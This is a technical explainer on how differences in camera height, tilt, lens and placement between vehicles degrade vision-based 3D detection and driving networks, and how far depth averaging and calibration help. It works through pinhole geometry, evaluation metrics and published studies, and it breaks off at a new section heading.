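# Camera changes between vehicles in vision-based autonomous driving: why networks fail on new cameras, and how far image correction helps

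## What does a driving network get from its cameras?

A vision-based driving system turns camera images into a description of the vehicle's surroundings, or directly into a path for the vehicle to follow. A neural network does most of this processing, and it learns from images from one particular set of cameras. Carmakers mount different cameras in different places on different vehicle models, so a network moved to another model may receive images whose geometry differs from everything in its training data.

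Suppose a car 1.5 m tall is 20 m ahead on a flat road. A sports car has a forward camera in its bumper, 0.5 m above the ground, and a truck has one on its roof, 3 m up (the heights are illustrative). Both cameras have the same lens and point level, so the car ahead is 75 pixels tall in both images. In the sports car's image, the roof of the car ahead is 50 pixels above the horizon and its tyres are 25 pixels below. In the truck's image, the roof is 75 pixels below the horizon and the tyres are 150 pixels below it, and the top of the roof is visible.

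In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026), Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues built a benchmark around such comparisons. They replayed the same scenes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with cameras on a sports car, an SUV, a fire truck and a heavy goods vehicle.

### From a point on the road to a pixel

The pixel counts above follow from the pinhole camera model, which treats the camera as a single point through which every ray of light passes. OpenCV's *Camera Calibration*, the documentation of a widely used vision library, gives the model in one line (here with $K$ for the matrix that OpenCV writes as $A$):

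$$s\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{bmatrix}=K\,[R\,|\,t]\,P$$

$P$ is a point in space, written as its three coordinates followed by a 1, $u$ and $v$ are the column and row of the pixel where it lands, and $s$ is a scale factor that cancels out.

The calculation starts with the point in vehicle coordinates, which need an agreed origin. In the three public datasets that Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CoIn3D*, used, the origin lies on the ground below the centre of the rear axle. A rotation $R$ and a translation $t$ re-express the point along the camera's own axes:

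$$P_c = RP + t = (X_c, Y_c, Z_c)$$

$X_c$ runs to the right, $Y_c$ downwards and $Z_c$ forwards along the line of sight. $R$ and $t$ are the camera's **extrinsics**, its orientation and position relative to the vehicle. (Kuang and colleagues write them the other way round, from camera to vehicle. It is the inverse of the same transformation.)

The matrix $K$ then takes the point from camera coordinates to a pixel:

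$$u = f_x\frac{X_c}{Z_c}+c_x,\qquad v = f_y\frac{Y_c}{Z_c}+c_y$$

Dividing by $Z_c$ makes distant things appear smaller. The focal lengths $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the physical focal length divided by the size of one pixel on the sensor, so they are in pixels. The pair $(c_x, c_y)$ is the principal point, where the camera's line of sight meets the image, usually near its centre. The opening case assumed a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The tyres of the car ahead are 0.5 m below the sports car's camera and 20 m in front of it, so they appear 1,000 × 0.5 / 20 = 25 pixels below the principal point. They are 3 m below the truck's camera at the same distance, so they appear 1,000 × 3 / 20 = 150 pixels below it.

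Focal length in pixels depends on the image size as well as the lens. If software halves an image's width and height, the focal length and the coordinates of the principal point halve too. Networks usually work on reduced images. For example, Bader and colleagues rendered images 1,280 pixels wide, and one of their detectors shrank them to 704.

Camera specifications more often give the field of view, the angle that the image spans. For an image $W$ pixels wide with a central principal point, the two are linked by

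$$f_x=\frac{W}{2\tan(\mathrm{FOV}/2)},\qquad \mathrm{FOV}=2\arctan\frac{W}{2f_x}$$

Bader and colleagues' benchmark includes 65° and 120° lenses. On a 1,280-pixel image, the 65° lens has a focal length of about 1,005 pixels and the 120° lens about 370. Switching from the 65° lens to the 120° lens therefore shrinks the car 20 m ahead from 75 pixels to 28.

Real lenses also bend straight lines. OpenCV models most of this bending with a factor whose simpler form is $1+k_1r^2+k_2r^4+k_3r^6$, where $r$ is the distance from the optical axis in normalised coordinates (after the division by $Z_c$ and before $K$). If the factor falls towards the edge of the image, the picture bulges (barrel distortion); if it rises, the corners stretch outwards (pincushion distortion). A smaller tangential term shifts points sideways. The focal length, principal point and distortion coefficients make up the camera's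 **intrinsics**. **Calibration** means measuring the intrinsics and extrinsics, and a **camera rig** is the full set of cameras on a vehicle, with their number, intrinsics and extrinsics.

The projection loses something that calibration cannot restore. Every point along a ray through the pinhole lands on the same pixel, so a pixel and a perfect calibration give a direction and no distance, a limit that Stanford ASL's *Principles of Robot Autonomy I Course Notes* set out right after the calibration procedure. Running the equation backwards makes the missing piece explicit:

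$$P = R^{-1}\left(D\,K^{-1}\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{bmatrix}-t\right)$$

Calibration supplies every term on the right-hand side except the depth $D$. A second camera with a view of the same point can supply $D$ by triangulation. Otherwise the network has to estimate $D$ from the image's appearance, using regularities it learned from its training rig.

### Detectors and planners

Most research on changing cameras concerns multi-camera 3D detection. The network takes the images from all cameras, along with each camera's intrinsics and extrinsics, and detects objects. For each object, it returns the category, the size, and the position and orientation in vehicle coordinates. Kuang and colleagues sort these detectors into three families, which differ in how they convert pixels into 3D positions.

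Bottom-up detectors lift image features into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down grid around the vehicle. Lift-Splat-Shoot introduced the method, and BEVDet and BEVDepth follow it. An image network computes a feature vector for each small patch of each image and learns to estimate how far away the content of the patch is. The ray along which the patch lies is computed from the camera's calibration, and the estimated depth gives the position along that ray, which determines the grid cell that receives the feature. Another network then finds objects in the grid. BEVDepth also supervises the depth estimate during training with depths measured by lidar, a laser scanner.

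BEVFormer works top-down, starting from the grid cells. It uses the calibration to find where each cell falls in each image, then collects features from around that spot with cross-attention, a weighting learned in training. Bader and colleagues suggest that this learned weighting can make such a detector more sensitive to a new rig. But among the detectors that Embacher, Holtz and colleagues moved to a second vehicle in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025), the BEVFormer variants degraded least.

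The third family does not use the grid. PETR, the usual example, adds a 3D position embedding to every image feature, a vector that encodes the positions in space along that feature's ray. The network then searches the features with a set of object queries (900 in Bader and colleagues' configuration), each of which can become one detected object. Calibration enters the network only through the embedding. The network has to learn what each embedding implies about an object's position, and training on a single rig exposes it only to that rig's embeddings.

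End-to-end driving goes further and produces the path itself. Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, write such a planner as a function

$$\hat\tau = F(\{I_{t-K+1},\dots,I_t\},\,C)$$

where the $I$ are the latest $K$ sets of surround images (here $K$ is a count of frames), $C$ is the camera configuration, and $\hat\tau$ is a series of waypoints, the positions where the vehicle should be at successive moments. In some systems a conventional controller then turns the waypoints into steering, throttle and brake. Perception-based planners learn object detection and mapping alongside the path, and need large amounts of 3D annotation for it. Planners built on latent world models learn by predicting an internal representation of the coming scene and need less.

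Hashimoto and colleagues' own planner belongs to the world-model group. It uses calibration much as PETR does. A depth model and the camera parameters assign each pixel a 3D position, which the planner receives as an embedding. The planner learns how to map features to waypoints from recorded driving. Correct calibration does not guarantee that the planner will work on a new rig. When the researchers moved the cameras one metre lengthwise, they traced most of the planner's failure to the embeddings, which were computed with the correct new extrinsics but formed patterns that had never occurred in training.

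### The same road in different images

Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use differ statistically from its training data. Hashimoto and colleagues write the shift from a camera change as a move from $p(I\mid C_{\text{train}})$ to $p(I\mid C_{\text{test}})$, where $p(I\mid C)$ is the probability of encountering image $I$ with camera configuration $C$. This probability can change even when the road and traffic stay the same. If the car 20 m ahead brakes, the vehicle behind should slow down whether its camera is in the bumper or on the roof.

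Bader and colleagues enforced this separation in their simulator by recording the movements of all road users once and replaying them exactly for each of 14 rigs. The **cross-rig gap** is the performance lost when a network trained on one rig runs on another and nothing else changes. It has two causes that are easy to confuse. A new rig can make the network misread what is in the image, and it can also leave objects out of the image. In the same scenes, a ten-camera version of the SUV rig yielded 179,926 annotated objects and a six-camera version yielded 159,907.

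A new city or different weather changes the scenes themselves. *RoCA*, a method for adapting end-to-end planners, uses a new city as its example of a new domain. Different vehicle dynamics change how the vehicle responds to its controls and which paths it can safely follow, but not the visual task. *MVAdapt* (Oh and Park, 2026) addresses this problem by giving a planner the vehicle's mass, dimensions and drivetrain data. In practice, moving from a sports car to a truck changes both the cameras and the dynamics, so a road test of the whole system cannot by itself show how much of a drop in performance is due to the cameras.

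### Measuring detection

Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which ranges from 0 to 1. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Average precision summarises precision over the whole range of recall for one category, and mAP is the mean over categories. In nuScenes, a public driving dataset that many of these studies use, a detection counts as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the true centre on the ground, and the score is averaged over limits from 0.5 m to 4 m. Misjudging the distance to cars therefore lowers a detector's mAP even if it recognises every car.

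Kuang and colleagues also report NDS*, a reduced form of the nuScenes detection score:

$$\mathrm{NDS}^*=\tfrac16\Big[3\,\mathrm{mAP}+\sum_{e}\big(1-\min(1,e)\big)\Big]$$

The sum covers three mean errors $e$, calculated over the detections that match a real object: position in metres (mATE), size (mASE) and orientation in radians (mAOE). mAP has half the weight. A mean position error above one metre adds nothing to the sum.

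Low NDS* values need careful interpretation. When Kuang and colleagues moved BEVDepth from nuScenes to the Waymo dataset, which uses other cameras, its NDS* was 0.178 and its mAP only 0.040. The mAP contributed 0.02 of the NDS*. Most of the rest came from correctly estimating the size of the few cars it matched, which it misplaced by 1.3 m on average.

A test like this one, on a new rig or dataset with no adaptation, is **direct transfer**. The comparison value is the **oracle**, a network trained and tested on the target dataset, which serves as a practical upper bound. Bader and colleagues use a different yardstick. For a detector trained on rig $A$ and tested on rig $B$ they compute

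$$\Delta=\frac{\mathrm{mAP}(A\to A)-\mathrm{mAP}(A\to B)}{\mathrm{mAP}(A\to A)}$$

A fall from 0.16 to 0.08 is a relative gap of 50%, measured against the score on the old rig. If the new rig has poorer coverage, even a detector trained on it might score lower, and this formula counts that difference as transfer loss. The oracle comparison avoids this problem, but between public datasets it doesn't isolate the effect of the cameras, because streets and labelling habits change too.

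### Measuring driving

An **open-loop test** of a planner compares its planned path with a recording of what a driver did. The L2 error is the average straight-line distance in metres between planned and recorded positions. The collision rate is the percentage of planned paths that would have hit something in the recorded scene. The network never has to drive, which makes open-loop tests easy to run and also rather easy to do well in. In Hashimoto and colleagues' comparison, AD-MLP had the lowest L2 error, 0.29 m, although it uses no images and works only from the vehicle's own state of motion. The best camera-based planner, on the original cameras, had 0.48 m. The change in one planner's L2 error between two rigs is still informative, but a low error on its own is weak evidence that the planner makes good use of its cameras.

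In a **closed-loop test** the network drives, normally in a simulator, and its actions affect the images it receives next. If a planner drifts towards the kerb, it must plan its next move from the view beside the kerb. Small errors can therefore build up or cancel out, which a test on recorded images cannot show. Oh and Park use the measures of the CARLA Leaderboard, a standard set of simulated routes. Route completion is the percentage of the route that the vehicle covers before the run ends. The infraction score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.5 for each pedestrian hit, 0.6 for each other vehicle hit, 0.65 for each fixed object hit, 0.7 for each red light run and 0.8 for each stop sign run. The driving score is route completion multiplied by the infraction score. A vehicle that covers 90% of its route, hits one car and runs one red light gets 90 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 38.

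The driving score depends strongly on the vehicle. Oh and Park tested a planner that scored over 80 on the car it was trained for. Without adaptation, it averaged 19.31 across 27 vehicles. They attribute the drop to vehicle dynamics.

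## How much do cameras and their mounting differ between vehicles?

The three public datasets that Kuang and colleagues used come from four camera rigs, because Lyft recorded with two fleets. Across the four rigs, the front camera's focal length ranges from 880 to 2,050 pixels and its height from 1.5 m to 2.1 m. Lenses can vary more than this on a single vehicle. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes one with 11 cameras, whose fields of view range from 30° (telephoto) to 200° (fisheye).

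The table compares nine rigs. The nuScenes, Lyft and Waymo rows use Kuang and colleagues' rounded values. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for one of Toyota's test rigs and for T4, the rig used to train a detector in the open-source driving software Autoware. The other rows come from NVIDIA's *Physical-AI-AV (PAI) Dataset*, from *PAVE* (2025), a dataset for evaluating production autonomous vehicles, and from *DrivIng* (2026), which used an Audi Q8 e-tron, an electric SUV. Focal lengths marked ≈ are calculated with the pinhole formula, and dashes mark missing figures.

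| Rig | Cameras | Height, front / side (m) | Horizontal field of view, front / side | Focal length, front / side (pixels) | Image size, front / side (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 6 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 65° / 65° | 1,250 / 1,250 | 1,600 × 900 |
| Lyft, fleet 1 | 6 | 1.7 / 1.7 | 70° / 70° | 880 / 880 | 1,224 × 1,024 |
| Lyft, fleet 2 | 6 | 1.65 / 1.65 | 80° / 80° | 1,100 / 1,100 | 1,920 × 1,080 |
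| Waymo Open | 5 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 50° / 50° | 2,050 / 2,050 | 1,920 × 1,280 / 1,920 × 886 |
| NVIDIA PhysicalAI | 7 | – | 120° / 120° | – | – |
| PAVE | 4 | – | 120° / 120° | ≈750 / ≈750 | 2,592 × 1,944 |
| DrivIng (Audi Q8 e-tron) | 6 | – | 60° on four cameras, 100° on two | ≈1,660 and ≈810 | 1,920 × 1,080 |
| Toyota, five-camera rig | 5 | 1.73–1.78 | 86–89° | – | – |
| T4 | 5 | 1.95 / 1.72 | 70° / 70° | – | – |

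### Lens and image size

Lyft's second fleet has a longer focal length than its first but a wider field of view, because its images are 1,920 pixels wide instead of 1,224. The lenses are easier to compare when all images have the same width. If a network shrinks every image to a width of 704 pixels, the focal lengths become 752 pixels for Waymo, 550 for nuScenes, 506 for Lyft's first fleet and 403 for its second. The ratio between the longest and the shortest falls from 2.3 to 1.9. The remaining difference comes from the field of view, which shrinking doesn't change.

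The first Lyft fleet's images also differ in shape from those in nuScenes, being nearly square rather than wide. Resizing a whole Lyft image to 704 × 384 pixels would give it a horizontal focal length of 506 pixels and a vertical focal length of 330, so cars would look too wide for their height. Cropping avoids this distortion but discards part of the view.

Published fields of view can be inconsistent. Kuang and colleagues list 90° for the rear camera of nuScenes, which matches its focal length of 800 pixels. Zhu and colleagues give 110° as the widest view on the same rig, which may be the lens's nominal angle. Calculating the rear camera's focal length from 110° with a pinhole model would give only 560 pixels, which is 30% too short.

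NVIDIA's and PAVE's vehicles both pair a 120° front camera with a 30° telephoto camera. By the pinhole formula, the telephoto's focal length is about 4,840 pixels on PAVE's images, and a car ahead appears 6.5 times as wide in the telephoto image as in the wide one. The car's apparent width differs by a factor of 1.6 between the front cameras of nuScenes and Waymo.

For a 200° fisheye the pinhole model fails altogether, since a ray at 90° to the line of sight never meets the image plane. Carmakers use such lenses mainly for parking views. Among the camera models that NVIDIA supports is the equidistant, or f-theta, model:

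$$r=f\theta$$

Here $r$ is the distance from the image centre in pixels and $\theta$ is the angle from the line of sight in radians. The pinhole model instead uses $r=f\tan\theta$. With the same $f$, the two models' values of $r$ differ by about 10% at 30° from the line of sight and by a factor of four at 80°. A fisheye and an ordinary lens with the same nominal focal length therefore produce very different images away from the centre.

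### Height and tilt

nuScenes recorded with a Renault Zoe, a small hatchback 1.56 m tall according to *nuCarla* (2025). Zhu and colleagues put the cameras 1.50 to 1.59 m above the ground, level with the roof. A camera behind the Zoe's windscreen would have to sit lower. Lyft's and Waymo's cameras are higher still, so a network trained on all three datasets would have no examples from the height of a small car's windscreen camera.

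The cameras on the three Toyota rigs are mounted 1.73 to 1.82 m high. Waymo's cameras are 0.6 m higher than those of nuScenes according to Kuang and colleagues' figures, but 0.75 m higher according to Zhu and colleagues.

*Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, a study by Mercedes-Benz and two universities, places the cameras of a simulated subcompact 50 cm below those of a simulated SUV. Camera heights can vary more on a single truck. Bader and colleagues put cameras on the bumpers, mirrors and roof of their simulated heavy goods vehicle.

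Kuang and colleagues treat pitch, the upward or downward tilt of a camera, as generally zero. Zhu and colleagues' measurements support this for nuScenes, where every camera is within about 1° of level, but the Toyota cameras point down by up to 3.9°. At nuScenes' focal length of 1,250 pixels, a 3.9° downward tilt moves the horizon up by 85 pixels.

T4's front camera is level, but its side cameras point down by about 18°. With the nuScenes lens, an 18° tilt would move the horizon up by 406 pixels, close to the top edge of a 900-pixel-high image. The tilt also brings more of the road beside the vehicle into view. At the height of T4's side cameras, and with nuScenes' vertical view of 40°, the nearest visible road is 4.7 m away for a level camera and 2.2 m away for one tilted down by 18°. The simulated four-camera rig in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) is similar, with side cameras tilted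 down by 15° and level front and rear cameras.

### Position, number and overlap

In Kuang and colleagues' table, front cameras sit 1.5 to 1.7 m ahead of the rear axle. The front-left camera is 50 cm from the vehicle's centreline in nuScenes, 30 cm in Lyft and 10 cm in Waymo. These offsets are consistent with cameras clustered on the roof. The nuScenes car, a Renault Zoe, is 1.78 m wide, so a camera on its front wing or door mirror would be almost 90 cm from the centreline. The rear camera is directly above the rear axle in nuScenes and 80 cm ahead of it in Lyft, whereas a production car's reversing camera, mounted on the tailgate, sits well behind the axle.

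Camera positions from different sources may be measured from different origins. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* points out that CARLA measures from the centre of the vehicle and nuScenes from the centre of the rear axle. On a car with a 2.6 m wheelbase, the same coordinates would therefore describe camera positions roughly 1.3 m apart.

The number of cameras runs from one, on the smallest Toyota rig, to 11. Xiaomi's own driving data, described in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), also has 11 camera streams. How much of the surroundings a rig covers depends on the number of cameras together with their fields of view and their yaw, the direction each one faces in the horizontal plane. For distant objects, the overlap between neighbouring cameras is

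$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\mathrm{FOV}_1+\mathrm{FOV}_2}{2}-\Delta\text{yaw}$$

where $\Delta$yaw is the angle between the two directions. A negative result means a blind gap. The front and front-left cameras of nuScenes face 55° apart and each have a 65° view, so they overlap by 10°. In Lyft's data the angle between them is 60°, which gives an overlap of 10° for the first fleet and 20° for the second. Waymo's cameras are 45° apart and overlap by 5°. Its five cameras together cover 230° and leave 130° behind the vehicle unseen, so a network trained on nuScenes receives no image at all of traffic following a Waymo car.

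Triangulation works only where camera views overlap, which in these datasets means narrow strips between neighbouring cameras. A telephoto camera's view of the road ahead can also lie inside a wide camera's view, but if the two cameras sit close together, they have little separation for triangulation, and the telephoto mostly adds detail at long range.

### Why the designs differ

Bader and colleagues attribute differences in cameras and their mounting to vehicle segments, limited mounting space, cost targets and updates between generations. *Toward a universal perception layer* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026), the Porsche and Karlsruhe group's survey of driver assistance, adds trim levels and regional versions. It distinguishes variation in the individual sensor, in the whole sensor suite and in a sensor's state. Two cars of the same model can have different sensor setups because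 manufacturers may update, move or leave out sensors during the model's lifetime, and the sensors themselves degrade.

Body shape limits where a camera can go, even when vehicles use the same hardware. A forward camera behind the windscreen needs a clear view through glass that the wipers reach, so it usually sits near the top. Its height therefore depends on the roofline, and how far forward it sits depends on the slope of the glass. On a windscreen 30° from the horizontal, mounting the camera 10 cm higher also moves it 17 cm back. On a truck's almost vertical windscreen, the same change barely moves it back. Styling can limit the options further, since a slim mirror or pillar may have no room for a camera.

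Cost affects both the number of cameras and the choice of lenses. Six cameras need an average field of view of at least 60° to cover the full circle, and four need at least 90°. A manufacturer that reduces a surround-view system from six cameras to four therefore has to fit wider lenses or accept blind gaps. Wider lenses spread the same number of pixels over a larger angle, so distant objects lose detail unless the sensor has a higher resolution.

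Retrofit systems separate the sources of variation more cleanly. The company comma makes a driver-assistance device that owners install in their own cars. One generation of the device has one camera design, while its height and angle depend on the car and the installation. A new generation changes the camera as well. The description of comma's dataset on AlphaNeural lists four hardware generations whose resolution and field of view are not uniform. (Differences between nominally identical cameras, from manufacturing tolerances and later movement, come on top of all these design choices.)

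### Changes that come together

Moving to another body type changes several extrinsics at once. In the Mercedes-Benz study, the subcompact's cameras are lower than the SUV's, the front and rear cameras are 90 cm closer together, and the left and right cameras are 20 cm closer together. The researchers kept the number of cameras and the intrinsics the same, which isolates the effect of the body but makes the change smaller than many real ones, where the supplier, lens or number of cameras also changes.

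Camera setups differ more between a car and a truck than between two cars. On a truck with its cab above the front axle, the windscreen is ahead of that axle, so a windscreen camera is more than a wheelbase ahead of a coordinate origin at the rear axle. It also sits much higher than in a car, and designers may add cameras to cover the areas that a tall, long body hides. Bader and colleagues' base SUV has eight 65° cameras on its bumpers, front wings and door pillars. Their heavy goods vehicle has six 75° cameras and one 120° camera, some of them on the roof. Only five of their 14 simulated rigs change a single factor from the base SUV.

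Tests of one factor at a time can understate such a move because the effects multiply in the image. With a level camera at height $h$, a point on a flat road at distance $Z$ appears below the horizon by

$$\Delta v=\frac{f_y h}{Z}$$

In images from the nuScenes front camera, a point on the road 20 m ahead appears 94 pixels below the horizon. Raising the camera to Waymo's height of 2.1 m would increase this distance to 131 pixels, while using Waymo's lens and sensor at the original height would increase it to 154. Making both changes would increase it to 215. The combined increase is 122 pixels, but the two separate increases add up to 98, so considering each change alone misses a fifth of the combined effect. Tilt interacts with the lens in the same way, because the pixel shift it causes is also proportional to the focal length.

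Changes can also cancel out. Lyft's second fleet has higher cameras than nuScenes but a shorter focal length, so the same point on the road appears 91 pixels below the horizon in its front camera, only three pixels from its position in nuScenes. A test that changed only the height or only the focal length would exaggerate this shift in position. But a car 20 m ahead still appears 12% smaller in the Lyft image because of the shorter focal length.

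## Why does a network trained on one vehicle's cameras misjudge distance on another's?

Suppose a network trained only on the nuScenes front camera has to judge the distance of the car 20 m ahead in the Lyft image. In a nuScenes image, a car whose tyres meet the road on the same row is 20.7 m away, and a car that looks the same size is 22.7 m away. The error is much larger with Waymo's camera, which is mounted higher and has a longer focal length. These differences put the tyres where the nuScenes camera would show those of a car 8.7 m away.

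A single image does not determine distance. If every length in a scene doubles, including the camera's height above the road, each ray keeps its direction and the image stays the same. To estimate distance in metres from an image, a network needs at least one known length. On the road, the two obvious candidates are the size of a familiar object and the height of the camera.

### Two known lengths

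By the pinhole equation, an object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ spans $w$ pixels, where

$$w=\frac{fW}{Z},\qquad\text{so}\qquad Z=\frac{fW}{w}$$

A network that recognises a car can estimate its width $W$ fairly well. For a car 1.8 m wide and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, $fW$ is 1,800. A network trained only on images from this camera can learn $Z = 1{,}800/w$ without separating the car's width from the focal length.

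The camera's height gives a second estimate. Every point on a flat road lies a distance $H$ below a level camera, so $Y_c$ in the projection equation equals $H$. For the row $v$ where a tyre touches the road and the row $v_0$ of the horizon (here the same as $c_y$), this gives

$$v-v_0=\frac{fH}{Z},\qquad\text{so}\qquad Z=\frac{fH}{v-v_0}$$

This works for anything that stands on the road, whether or not the network recognises it. What the network has to learn is the product $fH$ and the row of the horizon, and both are fixed as long as the camera stays where it is. If the camera tilts upwards by an angle $\theta$, the formula becomes

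$$Z=\frac{fH}{(v-c_y)\cos\theta-f\sin\theta}$$

which Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2024), in *GVDepth*, use in a depth network for ground vehicles. They find the contact row more consistent than object size from one environment to another, but more sensitive to calibration errors. It also becomes less precise with distance, since an error of one pixel changes the estimate by about $Z^2/(fH)$. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a height of 1.5 m, that is 0.3 m at 20 m and 1.7 m at 50 m.

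### The same car through altered cameras

In the image from a level camera with these values, a car 50 m ahead is 36 pixels wide and touches the road 30 pixels below the horizon. The table gives the distances that the two learned formulas return if the camera changes and the network gets no information about the change.

| Camera | Contact point below the expected horizon | Distance from contact point | Width of the car | Distance from width |
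|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 30 px | 50 m | 36 px | 50 m |
| Height 2.0 m | 40 px | 37.5 m | 36 px | 50 m |
| Tilted up by 1° | 47.5 px | about 32 m | 36 px | 50 m |
| Tilted down by 1° | 12.5 px | about 120 m | 36 px | 50 m |
| Focal length 2,000 px | 60 px | 25 m | 72 px | 25 m |

The height error makes every car appear 25% too near, whatever its distance, but the percentage error from tilt grows with distance. A tilt of 1° moves the whole image by 17.5 pixels, which changes the distance estimate little for a car whose contact point is 150 pixels below the horizon but a great deal for one at 30 pixels. Beyond 86 m, a downward tilt of 1° lifts the contact point above the expected horizon, where the formula gives no meaningful distance.

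Changing the focal length introduces the same error into both formulas, so they give the same wrong distance. Changing the camera's height makes them give different distances, and the network's error then depends on how much weight it gives to each.

Turning the camera sideways by 1° leaves the car's size and row in the image almost unchanged, so the network still estimates its distance correctly, but the car appears 17.5 pixels to one side. If the network or its calibration does not account for the turn, the network places the car 0.87 m from its true position, a quarter of the width of a 3.5 m lane.

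### Which cue do networks use?

In the best-known test, *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) examined MonoDepth, a network that estimates a distance for every pixel. Its training images came from KITTI, a driving dataset whose cameras were fixed rigidly to one car. The researchers cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them into others, as if they stood at up to three times their original distance. In one set of images they changed both the size and the position of the car, as real distance would. In a second they moved the car up the image but kept its size, and in a third they shrank it but kept the point where it met the ground on the same row.

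MonoDepth's estimates stayed close to the true distance when both cues were present. With position alone, they were still fairly accurate, but slightly too large and more scattered. With size alone, the estimated distance did not change. MonoDepth evidently relied on the image row of the contact point and did not use the car's apparent size.

The network partly accounted for changes in the camera's tilt. Van Dijk and de Croon simulated tilts of 2° to 3° by cropping the images at different heights, then measured how far the horizon moved in the network's depth map. It moved by 71% of the true shift. In unaltered images, where the car's own pitching moved the horizon by up to 10 pixels, the figure was 60%. A network that accounted for 71% of a 1° tilt would place the car in the worked example at about 43 m or 60 m, instead of 32 m or 120 m if it ignored the tilt. The network also detected sideways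 tilt (roll) but underestimated it.

The contact point also had to be visible as an edge. A fridge and a dog pasted onto the road did not appear in the depth map until the researchers painted a shadow beneath them. Even then, the fridge appeared only up to the gap between its two doors. A car with only its bottom and side edges left appeared almost complete.

These results come from one network and one dataset, and van Dijk and de Croon did not change the camera's height. For *GenDepth*, Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2023) trained a depth network in CARLA on images from a single camera, then changed one camera parameter at a time, for example lowering the camera from 1.5 m to 1.2 m or tilting it by 10°. The network still traced the outlines of objects correctly, but it misjudged the distances of the road and the objects on it, mostly as the contact-row formula predicts. Lengthening only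 the horizontal focal length, which makes every car wider in the image, did not reduce accuracy. Some errors did not fit the formula, so the network must have used other cues too.

Newer depth models train on far more varied images, and the largest use tens of millions, according to *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026). A model trained on many cameras cannot rely on a single value of $fH$, so it needs another source for the camera's geometry. UniDepth, one such model, estimates that geometry from the image. When Koledić and colleagues tested it on the side cameras of DDAD, another driving dataset, its estimates of the camera parameters were wrong for reasons they could not identify, and its distances were off by about 72% on average. Metric3D, which takes the focal length as an input, was off by about 14% on the same cameras.

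### Camera height and errors of opposite sign

Object detectors have more information to use than networks that estimate depth pixel by pixel. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested two single-image detectors, GUP Net and DEVIANT. They trained both on 25,000 CARLA images from a camera at car height, then ran them in a different simulated town with the camera up to 70 cm lower, as on a small delivery robot, or up to 76 cm higher, as on a truck.

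The main score is average precision in per cent, where a detection counts as correct only if the predicted and true 3D boxes share at least 70% of their combined volume. GUP Net scored 53.8 at the training height, 9.5 at robot height and 7.2 at truck height. With the threshold lowered to 50%, it scored 76.5, 41.7 and 41.0.

GUP Net placed objects 0.63 m too near on average at truck height and 0.53 m too far at robot height. These errors are in the direction the contact-row formula predicts, but they are much smaller. Assuming a training height of 1.5 m, as in nuScenes, a network that used only the contact row would place every car a third too near at truck height, which is almost 7 m for a car 20 m away. GUP Net must therefore use other evidence too. Such small average errors still lower measured accuracy so much because the strict condition requires 70% overlap. For a 4.5 m long car seen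 from behind, a distance error of 0.8 m is enough to push the overlap below that, even if the box is otherwise perfect.

To find out which part of the prediction caused the errors, the researchers replaced parts of each predicted box with the true values. At truck height, the correct depth raised GUP Net's score from 7.2 to 39.0, while the correct dimensions left it at 7.2. Correcting the whole position, including depth, raised it to 80.7. Some of this last gain is probably also due to depth, because a box at the wrong distance along a slanting ray is also misplaced sideways or vertically.

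Kumar and colleagues explain the direction of the error with a simple model. Most detectors learn depth by regression, which means that they output a distance directly and training reduces its difference from the true one. The model treats this as a straight line,

$$\hat Z = z_{\max}-\beta(v_c-v_0)$$

where $v_c$ is the row of the object's centre, $z_{\max}$ is the distance assigned to the horizon and $\beta$ is a positive slope fitted to the training camera. Raising the camera by $\Delta H$ moves the object down the image by $f\Delta H/Z$ pixels, so the estimate falls by $\beta f\Delta H/Z$. A higher camera therefore makes objects seem too near, and a lower one too far.

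A detector can also find the contact point in the image and use the camera's actual height to calculate the distance. Kumar and colleagues report that this ground-based depth errs in the opposite direction, but their proof is doubtful. They neglect the movement of the contact point because $\Delta H/Z$ is small, but the $H/Z$ term beside it is not much larger. If the movement is included, the error vanishes. In the worked example, the new height of 2.0 m and the new row of 40 pixels give 1,000 × 2.0 / 40, which is exactly 50 m.

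In measurements, a version of the detector with only ground-based depth placed objects 0.55 m too far away at truck height and 0.80 m too near at robot height. One possible reason is that the network has to predict the contact row, and its predictions may stay too close to the rows seen in training. If the network put the contact point at 38 pixels instead of 40, the formula would return 52.6 m.

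Since the two errors have opposite signs, CHARM3R averages the two depths inside the detector. This brought the mean depth error to within 0.1 m of zero at both extremes. GUP Net's score rose from 7.2 to 27.3 at truck height and from 9.5 to 19.5 at robot height, without loss at the training height. DEVIANT improved by similar amounts. But GUP Net scored much higher when trained at the new heights, reaching 62.3 at truck height and 71.0 at robot height, so averaging closed 37% of the gap at truck height and 16% at robot height. The mean error can also be near zero even when errors on individual cars are large, and beyond 30 m the detector was poor with or without averaging.

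Averaging with learned weights worked worse overall than fixing the weights at one half. The learned weights scored higher at the training height, with 56.5, but only 9.5 at truck height. Training at a single height would be expected to favor regression, because regression is more accurate at that height, where ground-based depth alone scores 26.6, and the training data contain no examples of regression failing at other heights.

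So far, there is little evidence from real images that averaging helps. Kumar and colleagues trained GUP Net on nuScenes, where the camera is 1.51 m above the ground, and tested it on CODa, which a robot recorded on a university campus with a camera at 0.75 m. For cars, at 50% overlap, the score was 0.02 without averaging and 0.30 with it, compared with 28.6 for the oracle. On nuScenes itself, averaging lowered the score from 18.4 to 14.8. The researchers attribute the low CODa scores to the other differences between the datasets, which is plausible, but the benefit on real vehicles remains unproven.

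### Why surround-view networks fail despite calibration

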